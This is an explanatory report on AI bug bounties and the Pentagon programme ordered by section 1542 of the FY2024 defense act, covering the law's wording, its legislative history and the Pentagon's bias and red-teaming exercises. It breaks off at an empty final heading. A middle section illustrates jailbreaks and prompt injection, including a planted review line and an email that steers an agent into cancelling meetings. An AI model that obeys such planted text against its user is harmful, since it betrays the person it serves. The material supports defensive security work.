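# Bug bounties for AI foundation models and the Pentagon programme ordered in the FY2024 defense act

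## What is a bug bounty, and what is a foundation model?

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders for reporting flaws in a product. The organisation publishes rules on what people may test and which flaws it will pay for. Software companies have long used bounties to find security holes in websites, phones and operating systems, and the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) has run them on its own websites since Hack the Pentagon in 2016. Congress extended the idea to artificial intelligence in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2024, one of the yearly laws on defence policy. In section 1542, it told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) to develop a bug bounty programme for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

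Bounties took shape around ordinary software, and a single report about a piece of ordinary software shows most of how they work.

### One report from start to finish

curl is a free program that fetches and sends data over the internet, and many other applications contain its code in the form of a library, libcurl. On 19 August 2024 a researcher, Hiroki Kurosawa, reported a flaw in the way curl checks that a server is genuine. A secure website proves its identity with a certificate, and the body that issued the certificate can later withdraw it, for instance after a thief copies the secret key. Under an arrangement known as OCSP stapling, the server sends along a recent statement from the issuer on whether the certificate still holds. According to curl's *OCSP stapling bypass with GnuTLS* (2024), some copies of the program rejected the certificate only if that statement read "revoked". Another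 error, such as "unauthorized", passed as fine.

A programme pays only for flaws within its scope, which defines the systems, types of flaw and test methods it accepts. Curl's published bounty rules, in an edition that quotes rates for 2025, cover the source code of released versions of curl and libcurl. They exclude the project's websites and documentation, experimental features that are off by default, and flaws in outside libraries on which curl relies. If curl misuses an outside library, however, the fault counts as curl's own and the bounty might apply. Kurosawa's finding affected only copies of curl that use GnuTLS, an outside encryption library, but the mistake was in how curl interpreted GnuTLS's responses.

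For the test, Kurosawa set up a server that always returned the "unauthorized" answer. In *CVE-2024-8096*, Kurosawa, using the handle kurohiro (2024), reproduced the faulty lines of code and gave two steps that anyone on the curl team could follow to get the same result: prepare a copy of curl with GnuTLS, then run one command against the server. Kurosawa added that a copy with OpenSSL, a rival library, correctly gave an error. The entire impact statement was "Bypassing OCSP verification".

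The next step is triage, which means checking whether a report is valid, new and serious, and deciding who must act on it. At curl, a member of the security team acknowledges the report, and the team investigates it and either accepts it or explains why not. A published list of things that are not vulnerabilities helps the team explain rejections. It includes small memory leaks and any attack that depends on tricking a user into running a malicious command.

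The team rated Kurosawa's flaw Medium. In curl's current scheme, a Medium problem usually becomes serious only if something else also goes wrong. Here, an attacker would first have needed a certificate that its issuer no longer vouched for. Such ratings depend on judgement even in ordinary software. The 2025 bounty rules based them on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used formula that turns features such as ease of attack into a number. The project has since abandoned CVSS as "a broken system", and its team now simply chooses between Low, Medium, High and Critical.

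Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote the fix. On 3 September the project gave advance notice to a private mailing list for people who package software for Linux and similar systems. On 11 September, 23 days after the report, it released version 8.10.0 with the fix and published its advisory. The full report became public later that day. Giving affected parties time to act before anyone publishes a flaw is called coordinated disclosure.

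Under curl's rules, researchers could claim a bounty only after the project had fixed and announced the flaw. OSV's *CURL-CVE-2024-8096* (2024), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records an award of $2,540. A separate fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, set the amount and paid it, and researchers could not appeal a decision. In the workflow that Bugcrowd sets out for its customers, the reward comes earlier, once the customer has confirmed the flaw and marked it as needing a fix. The timing matters little when a repair takes three weeks, but it matters a good deal when nobody knows how to repair the flaw.

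### Disclosure without payment, and the platforms

curl no longer pays at all. Its current policy rules out rewards for reported vulnerabilities, while the reporting channel, the severity levels and the promise to fix known bugs all remain. That makes it a vulnerability disclosure programme: a channel for reporting flaws that promises a response but no payment. (The procedure has changed in another way too. The project now asks people to post Low and Medium findings on its public issue tracker, so a report like Kurosawa's would be open to everyone from the start.)

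HackerOne's *VDP vs BBP*, a guide from one of the two best-known bounty platforms, says a disclosure policy should contain a statement of purpose, a scope, a safe harbour, reporting instructions, and an account of how the organisation will evaluate reports. The safe harbour is the organisation's promise not to take legal action against researchers, or act against their accounts, if they test in good faith and within the rules. Researchers need this protection because, as HackerOne's *Understanding Public and Private Bug Bounties and Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* warns, many countries define illegal hacking so broadly that a person can get into trouble merely for disclosing a flaw found by accident.

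A bounty needs the same parts as a disclosure programme plus a price list, which tends to narrow its scope. HackerOne's *Bug Bounty vs. VDP* notes that disclosure programmes can cover more systems, whereas bounties usually have set targets, reward tiers and response deadlines. Bounties also attract more attention from skilled researchers because they pay. An organisation can run both, with a disclosure channel for everything it owns and a bounty for the systems it most wants people to attack.

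The host of a bounty also chooses whether to admit everyone or only people it invites, and whether to keep the programme open indefinitely or for a few weeks. It can offer "closed box" testing, in which researchers get only what the public can use, or "open box" testing, in which they get more, such as source code or internal documents. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) reproduces a chart of these choices by the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that works on harms from algorithms.

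HackerOne and Bugcrowd host the rules and reporting form for a bounty, bring in researchers and, as a paid service, do the first round of triage. According to Bugcrowd's *Engineered Triage Guide* (2023), staff check that a report is in scope, then whether it is a duplicate, and then whether they can replicate it, asking the researcher for any missing steps. Bounties generally do not pay for duplicates. Bugcrowd's *Vulnerability Priority* ranks reports from P1, for flaws that let an attacker run code remotely or steal money, down to P5, which includes behaviour that is intentional or that the customer accepts as a business risk.

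HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works* describes an AI system that typically reviews a report within 5 to 15 minutes of submission and can close it as a duplicate or spam if its confidence is high enough. Human analysts confirm the remaining reports, explain how to reproduce the issues, and suggest a severity and an award. The customer's team then reviews the finding and can change its severity. Researchers also have a public score, which gives them a reason not to submit guesses. Under the rules in HackerOne's *Report States*, a report that leads to a fix adds seven points, one with no valid, reproducible issue subtracts five, and spam subtracts ten.

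### What a foundation model is

A foundation model is an AI model trained on very broad data that its developer or others can adapt to many tasks. U.S. Congress' *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* defines a "foundational artificial intelligence model" as a generative model that is trained on broad, unlabelled data and can be used for different tasks with minimal fine-tuning. A generative model produces material such as text, images or computer code. Unlabelled data is raw material to which nobody has attached the right answers, and fine-tuning is a short round of extra training on examples of a particular job.

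An email spam filter has one job, and its owner can count how often it makes a mistake, whereas the same foundation model may summarise a contract, write a poem or write a database query. curl's documentation describes how applications should call its functions, and the team can reject a report that depends on using them in some other way, but no manual sets out the correct response to everything a person might type into a chatbot.

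People usually use a foundation model through other software. Suppose a public library puts a chat assistant on its website, and a borrower types a request to renew two books and asks when the branch closes. Ordinary web software checks who the borrower is, adds the library's system instructions, which set out what the model is for and what it should avoid, and sends the instructions and the request to the model. A safety classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks forbidden content, may check the request before it reaches the model. The model produces either an answer or a request to use a tool, in this case the catalogue's renewal function. Ordinary code renews the books and returns the result to the model, which writes its reply. A classifier may also screen the reply before the borrower sees it.

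Any of these parts can fail. The model may give a made-up closing time. The system instructions may leave out a rule that the library took for granted. The safety classifier may block an innocent question about a crime novel or let through something it should have stopped. The renewal tool may accept changes to anybody's loans, and the web software may show one borrower another's conversation. Bounties have always covered flaws of this last kind, which have nothing to do with AI. A draft bill from the Senate Commerce Committee likewise defines a model as a component of an AI system.

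The division into parts makes it harder to decide who should receive a report, because the library probably wrote only the instructions and bought the rest. It also makes it harder to identify exactly what is broken. curl could state that the flaw affected versions 7.41.0 to 8.9.1 in copies that use GnuTLS. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. The developers among them stressed that one model can take many forms. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. To repair a flaw, developers need to know the model, the version, the route of access and even the user's location, since laws differ. Most of the reporting systems asked only for the model's name or left the other details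 to an open text box.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and agents

Some flaws in AI products have no close counterpart in a program like curl, and they have acquired names of their own.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give output its safeguards are meant to block. Suppose a school sets up a homework helper to give hints but never finished answers. A pupil asks it to write a scene in which a teacher reads the answer key aloud, and the finished answers appear in the dialogue. The pupil has jailbroken the helper with a typed request, without breaking into any computer system.

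A universal jailbreak is one technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests. The scene with the teacher would be universal if the pupil could paste the same opening in front of any question in any subject, and also get the helper to write whole essays that it should decline. If it works for only one algebra problem, it is an ordinary jailbreak. Longpre and colleagues use "universal" differently, writing of "universal flaws" when one flaw affects many AI systems at once.

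In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting text where a model will process it, and the model follows that text against the user's interest. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the reviews of a pancake recipe, and one reviewer has added a line telling AI systems to praise the recipe and leave out all complaints. The user gets a glowing summary and doesn't know why. This is possible because the model receives both the user's request and the reviewer's line as text, and nothing in the text reliably marks which one is an instruction.

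An agent is a model connected to tools that let it act, such as by browsing or running code. For example, an assistant that can read a person's email and edit their calendar might find a message from the dentist and enter the appointment. Tools also let a prompt injection do more harm. The line planted in the recipe reviews could only spoil a summary, but a similar line in an email could lead the agent to cancel next week's meetings.

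### How the idea passed from software to AI

The first suggestions for AI bounties were more about unfairness than security. Kucenko and colleagues trace bounties for AI bias to two articles from 2018. A bias bounty pays people who show that a model's output is systematically unfair or skewed, for example that a recruiting tool marks down women's applications.

In April 2020, Brundage and colleagues (2020) made a fuller proposal in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report with 59 authors on how AI developers could back up claims about their own systems. They saw "too little incentive, and no formal process" for people outside a company to look for bias and safety problems. Journalists and civil society groups had been doing much of that work, and users took complaints to social media. The report recommended that developers pilot "bias and safety bounties", which it distinguished from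 red-teaming, the commissioned adversarial testing of a system by a chosen team. It treated red-teaming mainly as work for a company's own staff.

Brundage and colleagues were cautious about the analogy with software. Computer security had norms, though no consensus, on how long to keep a new flaw secret while the vendor fixes it, but AI had none. Developers would have to work out how to price problems of different severity and how to judge submissions, and a badly specified bounty could draw talent into the wrong work. Brundage and colleagues also doubted that there were enough bounty hunters to give strong assurance. Curl paid only after a flaw was fixed, but they suggested that in some contexts an AI developer might pay for information about a flaw with no ready remedy, because accurate documentation of a system's limits is useful to the people who rely on it.

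*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, *Science*, December 2021) restated the proposal and put more weight on history. Software vendors and outside security researchers had begun as antagonists, but bounties combined with agreed periods of silence got researchers paid and gave companies time to fix flaws. The academics and reporters who were uncovering harms from AI still had limited access to the systems and often poor relations with the developers, much as security researchers once had. The paper could now cite a first experiment, Twitter's July 2021 bounty for biases in its image-cropping algorithm. It added that bounties do not shift the burden from developers, who should also spend more on finding flaws before release.

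## What does section 1542 require?

Congress ordered the CDAO to develop a bug bounty programme for foundation models, but did not require it to open the programme to anyone. The deadlines in section 1542 run from 22 December 2023, when President Biden signed the defence act. The CDAO had 180 days, until 19 June 2024, to develop the programme, and a year, until 22 December 2024, to brief Congress.

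### A duty to develop, a permission to run

Under the first paragraph of section 1542, the CDAO "shall develop" a bounty for foundation models "being integrated into the missions and operations" of the department. Under a later paragraph, it "may carry out" the programme. In American statutes, "shall" normally imposes a duty, while "may" gives permission. The office could therefore comply by setting the bounty's scope, payments and reporting procedure without ever launching it. Congress did not define how complete a programme must be to count as developed, so a short plan might be enough.

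The choice of verb looks deliberate, because Congress used stronger ones in the next two sections. Under section 1543, the Secretary of Defense "shall establish" a prize competition for tools that detect or watermark AI-generated material. Under section 1544, the Secretary must "develop and implement" a process for checking the department's AI against a testing framework. Section 1542 permits a live bounty rather than requiring one, but other parts of it are good evidence that Congress expected one. They refer to suppliers taking part, which would make little sense if the programme never opened, and they require the briefing to Congress to cover implementation as well as development.

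Even the duty to develop the programme is "subject to the availability of appropriations". As the Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA* (2024) explains, a defence authorization act sets policy and authorises spending, but the money comes from separate appropriations acts. Section 1542 specifies no amount. *FY24 NDAA AI Tracker* (Kaushik, Alexander and Titus, 2023) follows the budget figures for the CDAO's office through Congress. The administration requested about $667 million for development and research, in three broad budget lines, none of them labelled as a bounty. For the largest line, it requested $615 million; the Senate's appropriators proposed $246 million, mainly because they moved money to other programmes, and the House passed $705 million. A bounty would probably take up little of a budget that size, but Congress reserved none of it for one.

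The CDAO "may collaborate" on the design with other federal departments and agencies with expertise in cybersecurity and AI, but is not required to. The section does not mention AI companies, bounty platforms or independent researchers.

The paragraph on contracts again uses "shall", so the Secretary must ensure, "as may be appropriate", that any contract the Secretary enters into "allows for participation" in the bounty. This matters because a company that sells the department access to a model will usually keep control of it and may forbid outsiders to attack it. Taken literally, "any contract" would include one for boots or catering, so some qualification was necessary. But Congress did not explain who decides what is appropriate, by what test, or whose participation it meant. Most likely a supplier has to let researchers test its model, although the words could also cover the supplier's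 own staff entering as researchers. The duty applies when the Secretary makes a contract, so it gives the department no power to reopen contracts it has already signed.

Under the last paragraph, headed "Rule of construction", section 1542 does not require the department to use any foundation model or to run a bounty before integrating one. Section 1544 is stricter. Under the process it describes, the department must report and repair any AI technology that fails the testing framework and, if the repairs do not work, stop using the technology until they do. Section 1542 does not require any of these steps when a bounty hunter finds a flaw.

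The briefing goes to the congressional defence committees (the armed services and appropriations committees of the House and Senate). It has to cover the bounty programmes that the CDAO "considers relevant" and the office's long-term plans for them, so the CDAO could spend much of it on bounties for other kinds of system. The CDAO doesn't have to put anything in writing. By contrast, section 1545, which orders a study of weaknesses in military AI, calls for a final report in unclassified form, with a classified annex if necessary.

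### Which systems fit the definition

The statute defines a foundation model as an adaptive, generative model that is trained on unlabeled data and can do different tasks after minimal fine-tuning. Congress set no minimum size and did not distinguish commercial models from those the department builds itself.

The language model behind a chatbot easily fits the definition. It generates text, its developer trained it on a vast stock of raw text, and it can draft or translate a memo with no further training. Developers usually add a second stage of training on examples that people have written or rated, which are labelled data in a sense. This second stage should not take the model outside the definition, since Congress did not require a model to learn only from unlabelled data.

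"Adaptive" is harder to interpret. It could mean that people can adapt the model to new tasks, which repeats the end of the definition. It could also mean that the model keeps learning while in use, but that would exclude most commercial language models, which stay fixed after release until developers replace them with new versions. The first meaning is much more likely, because Congress can hardly have intended a programme for foundation models that left out nearly all of them.

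Some other systems are doubtful, or fall outside:

| System | Does it fit? |
|---|---|
| Image generator | Probably. It generates, but it often learns from pictures paired with captions, and a lawyer could call a caption a label. |
| Image classifier that marks vehicles in aerial photographs | No. It sorts pictures and does not generate anything, and people have usually labelled its training images. |
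| Language model with heavy extra training to turn mechanics' notes into part numbers | Yes, if it can still do other work with little retraining. Doubtful, if the extra training has left it fit for one job. |
| Agent that manages calendars | The language model inside it fits. The surrounding software and tools are not a model. |

Excluding image classifiers is a major limitation for a military programme. If a researcher found that a certain pattern of paint hid a lorry from a classifier, that could matter a great deal in a war, but a bounty that kept strictly to the statutory definition would not pay for the finding.

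In the case of the heavily retrained model, the base model the department started from would still qualify, and a flaw in the mechanics' version may well come from that base. The CDAO would need a rule for such cases, because the researcher may have access only to the finished version and be unable to tell where the flaw began.

It is harder to tell whether section 1542 covers flaws in AI agents, because some of those flaws lie in ordinary software rather than in the model. For example, a calendar agent might let one officer cancel another's meetings because the calendar tool doesn't check who made the request. The heading of the relevant subsection refers to AI "products", which would include the tool, but the text below it and the definition refer to "models". Congress used a wider term in section 1545, where it ordered a study of "artificial intelligence-enabled military applications"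 and listed foundation models as only one of the things to examine.

The words "being integrated" also leave some doubt about timing. They clearly cover a model the department is now connecting to its systems. It is less certain that they cover a model that has been in service for two years, although each new version arguably restarts integration.

Section 1542 specifies what the programme must cover but does not forbid the CDAO to add classifiers or whole agents. The department had already run bounties on its websites for years without section 1542. DefenseScoop's *Compromise NDAA includes AI bug bounty program, prize competition for detection and watermarking* reported that in July 2023, five months before the act, the CDAO had asked industry to set up and run a bias bounty.

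### How the wording changed in Congress

The bounty was the idea of Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota. He had worked on it for more than a year when Elkind interviewed him in July 2023 for *Senate takes first steps to regulate AI in annual defense bill* (2023). It entered the Senate's defence bill through the managers' package, a set of 51 amendments that the committees had put together over a weekend. On 18 July, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, presented the AI amendment as joint work with Rounds, Todd Young and Martin Heinrich (Congressional Record, 2023). Kaushik and colleagues list the bounty as section 6097 of the package. Neighbouring sections called for reports on AI in financial regulation and on data sharing, and for a study of weaknesses in military AI.

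Rounds also introduced the bounty in two bills outside the defence bill. On 26 July he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Bug Bounty Act of 2023* (2023), or S. 2502. On 17 October, after the Senate had passed its defence bill by 86 votes to 11, he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023* (2023), or S. 3050, with Schumer, Young and Heinrich as co-sponsors. It contained the bounty and the three neighbouring provisions. The wording of the bounty differs between versions as follows.

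| | S. 2502, July 2023 | S. 3050, October 2023 | Section 1542, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | "products" that the department is incorporating | "models" that it is integrating into missions and operations | As in S. 3050 |
| Money | No condition | Only if Congress has provided funds | As in S. 3050 |
| Contracts | Every contract must allow participation | The same, "as may be appropriate" | As in S. 3050 |
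| Definition of the model | None | Included | Almost word for word the same |
| Running the bounty | "may carry out" | "may carry out" | "may carry out" |

The change to the contract clause mattered most in practice. S. 2502 would have prevented an AI company from signing a Pentagon contract that excluded the bounty programme. The enacted text allows such a contract if the department accepts that participation would not be appropriate in that case. The company can therefore bargain over participation, and a contracting official who wants a quick deal can lawfully concede it. The qualification also avoids applying the clause to purchases such as boots and catering, but Congress could have done this more narrowly by limiting the clause to AI contracts.

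As the last row of the table shows, Rounds's own bill, S. 2502, already permitted the bounty and included the rule that no model has to wait for one. The weak duty was therefore not a concession that the House or the Pentagon won late in the negotiations.

S. 2502 may be the oldest of the drafts, although Rounds introduced it eight days after Schumer had described the amendment on the Senate floor. Kaushik and colleagues summarised section 6097 as a bounty for foundation models that the department is integrating. That summary is closer to the October wording than to the "products" of S. 2502. The full official title in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2502* (2023) also refers to "dual-use" models, meaning models with both civilian and military uses. That phrase appears nowhere in the operative text and looks to be left over from earlier wording.

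Accounts conflict on whether the House had also passed the bounty. Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Advance Artificial Intelligence Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* (2023), a law firm's summary, lists it among the provisions that both chambers had passed. DefenseScoop reported that only the Senate had it. DefenseScoop is probably right, because Kaushik and colleagues' list of AI provisions in the House committee's bill contains no bounty, and the enacted text closely follows the Senate's. If so, the House accepted the Senate's programme and the negotiators made mostly minor changes. They corrected the CDAO's title, which both of Rounds's bills had given as "Chief Data and Artificial Intelligence Officer", and changed "government agencies" to federal departments and agencies.

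The negotiators released the joint text on 6 December, according to NGAUS's *FY24 NDAA Full Conference Report* (2023), a memorandum from the National Guard's association. The Senate approved it by 87 to 13 a week later, and the House by 310 to 118 the next day. Axios described the act as Congress's only successful effort that year to make new AI policy, and listed the bounty first among the notable provisions.

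### What the sponsors wanted

The sponsors described the bounty as a security measure. Schumer told the Senate that it would "help sniff out vulnerability in AI systems" at the department. In a second speech, on the Senate's consideration of the defence bill (*Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate Moving Forward With Consideration*), he spoke of ethical hackers who would find vulnerabilities "in our defenses". Rounds told Elkind that adversaries were also using AI and that the country needed ways to protect itself. He traced the amendment's proposals to an AI commission's recommendations and called them a "very simple first step".

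Senator Todd Young's office described the bounty more loosely in *Young Votes for Annual Defense Bill to Support Troops, Address Global Threats* (2023), as a programme "for red-teaming efforts" to identify flaws in large AI systems. Red-teaming is normally done by a chosen team, so even the sponsors may not have had quite the same programme in mind. "Flaws" is also broader than "vulnerabilities", and could include a model's tendency to make things up or treat people unfairly.

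Senator Mike Rounds introduced wording that required the CDAO only to develop an AI bug bounty. *Rounds Secures South Dakota Victories in Senate NDAA*, published by his office, overstated this by announcing that the Secretary of Defense would have to "establish" one.

### What Congress left out

Congress did not define "bug bounty" or "bug". BillSponsor's *Artificial Intelligence Bug Bounty Act of 2023* (2023), a summary of S. 2502, describes the reward only as "incentives". An incentive does not have to be money, and section 1542 sets no minimum or maximum reward and does not expressly require cash.

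Section 1542 also contains no rule on who may take part. The CDAO could admit anyone in the world, only American citizens, or only people with a security clearance. Congress supplied only a rough scope out of the parts that HackerOne's guide expects in a disclosure policy. It did not promise researchers a safe harbour, explain how the department should judge their reports, set a deadline for repairs, or specify whether anyone may publish a finding.

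Congress put much more detail into the next section, 1543, which sets up a prize competition, than into section 1542. Section 1543 lists the kinds of organisation that may enter, including companies, universities and federal agencies, and names the official in charge. It sets the first briefing on the rules for 120 days after enactment, with yearly briefings until the competition's authority expires on 31 December 2025. It also cites section 4025 of title 10 of the US Code, the standing law under which the Pentagon can award prizes.

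Section 1542 has no equivalent authority for payments, so the CDAO has to find a legal basis for them elsewhere, for instance by hiring a company to run the bounty and pay the researchers. The lack of that authority does not make payment illegal, since the department had been paying people through its software bounties since 2016. The section also sets no end date for the programme. The June 2024 deadline applied only to development, so the permission to carry out the programme did not lapse when it passed.

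### Firmer duties in the same act

Most of the act's other provisions on the security of military AI place stricter requirements on the department than the bounty provision does. Section 1544 gave the Secretary 120 days, until 20 April 2024, to complete a long list of tasks. These included developing and implementing a plan to protect the integrity, availability and privacy of AI models, including large language models, during training, development and use. The Secretary also had to produce a plan to defend the department's people and systems against hostile AI, and a strategy for generative AI, including its cybersecurity. The Secretary had a further month to brief Congress on the results.

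The same list required a plan to identify commercial language models and make them available, where appropriate, on classified networks. Congress had asked for an outside testing programme two sections earlier, but most outsiders cannot reach models on those networks.

Section 1545, on the weaknesses of AI-enabled military applications, overlaps most with the bounty. It required the Secretary to assess whether the testing, training and auditing of individual foundation models were adequate, how several AI applications behave together, and whether greater agency in a system makes new behaviour harder to detect. S. 3050 would have given this work to the CDAO and required it to coordinate with the Pentagon's research agency (DARPA), its testing director and others. The enacted version makes the Secretary responsible and omits the list of partners.

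The two timetables were poorly coordinated. The CDAO had to give Congress an interim briefing on the study by 19 June 2024, the same day that the bounty programme was due. The final report, the department's own account of where its AI was weak, was not due until 22 December, six months after the CDAO had to decide what outsiders should look for.

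## What has the Pentagon done so far?

The Pentagon has not publicly announced a bug bounty under section 1542. It was already running bounties on its websites when Congress passed the law, and in early 2024 it paid members of the public to look for bias in a language model. In another exercise, announced in January 2025, military health workers tested three more models, apparently without pay. Since then the department has given its staff access to commercial models such as Gemini and ChatGPT, and most of the team that ran its software bounties has resigned.

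### Hack the Pentagon

The Defense Digital Service (DDS), a small team the department created in 2015 to bring Silicon Valley methods into the Pentagon, started Hack the Pentagon in 2016. In the first exercise, from 18 April to 12 May, HackerOne invited people to attack several of the department's public websites. About 1,400 people registered and 250 sent in reports, according to *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, an account by the U.S. Digital Service, the White House technology unit behind DDS. FCW's *Pentagon names firms to run bug bounty program* (2016) gives the total as 1,189 reports. Of these, 138, or about one in nine, described real flaws that nobody else had reported. The department's earlier penetration tests, in which contracted specialists attack a system, had missed all of them.

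The first report arrived 13 minutes after launch, and individual payments ranged from $100 to $15,000, according to HackerOne's *Hack the Pentagon*. Bounties came to about $75,000, half of the programme's total cost. The department estimated that an outside firm would have charged more than $1 million for a similar audit, but the U.S. Digital Service's account does not explain how the department reached that figure.

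Besides sorting reports, HackerOne could quickly hire a firm to run background checks, and it reassured hackers who suspected that the government wanted their names for a database. DDS and the department's lawyers had to work out whether they could pay bounties to government employees. The department kept a standby team that fixed flaws almost as soon as they were reported. It could do this because it controlled the websites, but it can't retrain a model that belongs to Google.

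In October 2016 the department set up a standing arrangement for its branches to buy bug bounties from two companies, HackerOne and Synack. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Synack received $4 million for three years of exercises. In the first exercise, Synack's researchers broke within hours into an internal system that moves sensitive files between networks, including classified ones. The department has therefore let outsiders attack more than its public websites, though it chose them through a contractor.

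By March 2023 the Pentagon had run more than 40 bug bounties and found over 2,100 flaws, according to DefenseScoop's *DDS rolls out new website to help Pentagon scale bug bounties* (2023). Researchers were paid more than $650,000 in total, or roughly $310 a flaw, according to SC Media's *Pentagon launches new website for bug bounty programs*. Hack U.S., a week-long event in 2022, drew 648 reports, of which the department could act on 349. The department paid $75,000 in bounties and another $35,000 in bonuses and awards for the event, according to The Record.

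CDAO's *The Hack the Pentagon Bug Bounty Playbook* (2022) sets out the routine DDS had by then: four weeks to prepare, four weeks for the attack and four weeks to wrap up, starting once the department has chosen a company to manage the researchers. Researchers sign up with a platform such as Bugcrowd, HackerOne or Synack because DDS does not work with them directly. Most of the bounties are unclassified, according to a CDAO fact sheet.

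On 14 December 2023, the day the House gave final approval to the defence act, the office announced a one-year bounty, with an option to extend it. CDAO's *Continuous Bounty* (2023) describes it as the department's first of this kind. Bugcrowd ran it with invited researchers, and the office planned to admit the public later. A "rapid response" option let Bugcrowd send researchers after a specific critical flaw, across all of the department's public systems, in less than 72 hours. At first the bounty covered only DDS's own public websites. The office planned to add other CDAO systems, which might eventually have included AI models, but the announcement did not mention AI models.

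### The 2024 bias bounty

The CDAO's first bounty on a language model grew out of its call to industry on 12 July 2023. The call invited companies to propose a bias bounty for a large language model or another generative system. Companies had nine days to submit a two-page paper, and the best would then pitch in person (Edwards, 2023, *CDAO Issues Industry Call for AI Bias Bounty Program*). The CDAO wanted to hear about their experience with bounties and with finding bias in algorithms.

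The office launched the bounty on 29 January 2024, five weeks after President Biden signed the act, and ran it until 27 February. The office promised two exercises. Perez (2024), a reporter at the trade publication MeriTalk, lists the software firm ConductorAI and Bugcrowd as one set of partners and a group called BiasBounty.AI as the other. ConductorAI and Bugcrowd ran the first exercise, and DDS advised. Anyone could enter, and HSToday reported that participants needed no coding experience.

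The prize pot was $24,000, about a third of what the department had paid out in its first website bounty. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* quotes the rules, which defined bias as a disproportionate effect on a group that federal law protects, such as people of a certain race, sex, age or religion. ConductorAI and Bugcrowd scored the reports against a rubric and divided the money. The bounty was not set up to reward other serious flaws, such as the model inventing a regulation or giving instructions for a weapon.

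The most detailed public account is *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, by the winner, a GitHub employee called Keith who blogs as securingdev. It describes a contest with two rounds. The first 35 people to produce five valid findings qualified for the second, where most of the prize money went to the top three. Participants typed into a chat window connected to an open-source language model. They had to invent "conceivable but notional DoD use cases" and press a button to report any answer that favoured or discriminated against a protected group.

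Keith gave the model fictional rosters and asked who should go to officer training, or whose whistleblower complaint should be handled first. Asked to choose among company proposals that included details about the chief executives, the model regularly chose companies led by men with traditional English names. It discriminated against pregnant women. For a made-up medical research project, it favored healthy young men despite instructions to choose a diverse group.

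Proving this kind of flaw is harder than proving one in curl, where the same command gives the same error every time. Keith recorded the model choosing the same three people out of five, ten times in a row, and calculated that this would happen by chance less than 0.06% of the time. If the choices were random and independent, the probability would be much lower, about one in a billion, because there are ten possible groups of three and nine later choices have to match the first. Neither figure proves bias, because a model that answers the same prompt consistently would also repeat a choice it made for good reasons. To show bias, a tester has to change only the candidates' sex or age and see whether the choice changes. Keith moved towards this method during the contest, holding most details constant and varying the one under test.

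The people judging the reports struggled too. According to Keith, they had no agreed categories for findings and no clear test of what counted as biased. They rejected some reports because the model had hedged with words such as "may" or "likely", including reports of answers that called women "likely to be caretakers in the home". Other reports passed the reproducibility check, but the client then decided, without giving a reason, that the answers weren't biased. ConductorAI and Bugcrowd also sometimes disagreed on how serious a finding was. When Keith asked Bugcrowd to correct the rating on perhaps a dozen reports, it marked them "Not Applicable" instead. ConductorAI changed some rules just before the second round to steer participants towards the findings it wanted.

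This is one contestant's account, and Keith had an interest in having more findings accepted. But Keith won, so had less reason than most to blame the judging, and also credits the organisers with holding a frank debriefing afterwards. Keith submitted 150 findings. If other finalists submitted a similar number, the organisers had to judge thousands of findings in a month, using a rubric they were still revising.

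The CDAO does not appear to have published the results. It has not publicly said how many reports were valid, what biases people found, or how the department used the findings. Craig Martell, who headed the CDAO at the time, had said that the outcome "could powerfully impact future DoD AI policies and adoption", but nobody outside the department can tell whether it did without the results.

There is also no clear evidence that the second exercise took place. The CDAO's news list, which runs to 16 July 2024, includes the January launch but no second bounty. A later CDAO release mentions one earlier exercise with "a financial bounty" and dates it to the spring of 2024. The first exercise ended in February, so this could conceivably be the second. More likely, the office meant the first and dated it imprecisely, since it would be odd to mention the second bounty and leave out the first.

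### The military medicine pilot

That later release, of 2 January 2025, announced the results of a different kind of test, which the department called a pilot of its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming programme. The CDAO had worked with the Defense Health Agency and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to test language models for two possible uses in military medicine: summarising a clinician's notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, OrangeSlices AI's reprint of the release, reports over 200 participants, three well-known models and over 800 findings.

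The participants included clinicians and healthcare analysts from the armed services, the Defense Health Agency and the military's medical university. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* gives further details from a Pentagon spokesperson. The office invited people who had expressed interest, and they took part voluntarily. They worked with fictional cases instead of patients' records and did not know which company had made each model. The department declined to name the models even after the test.

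The department did not define a "finding". Its release refers to "potential vulnerabilities and biases", and the spokesperson would add only that some of the biases related to demographics. Hypothetical examples include a summary that left out a drug allergy, or a chatbot that gave a man and a woman different advice about the same chest pain. Perez described the total as "more than 800 vulnerabilities", leaving out the word "potential". It is unclear whether anyone removed duplicates, ranked the findings by seriousness or checked that each one could be reproduced. The 800 findings, about four per participant, therefore can't be compared with the 138 confirmed flaws from 2016.

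The pilot resembled a bounty in its large number of participants, but they were probably unpaid for their findings. The release mentions no rewards for them and describes only the earlier exercise as having used a bounty. The pilot also wasn't open to outsiders, since the participants were military health staff.

The department could not repair the companies' models itself, so it planned to turn the exercise's findings into benchmark datasets, standard sets of test questions for comparing future suppliers. A future bounty could do the same. The department was also writing a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises.

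### Is there a section 1542 programme?

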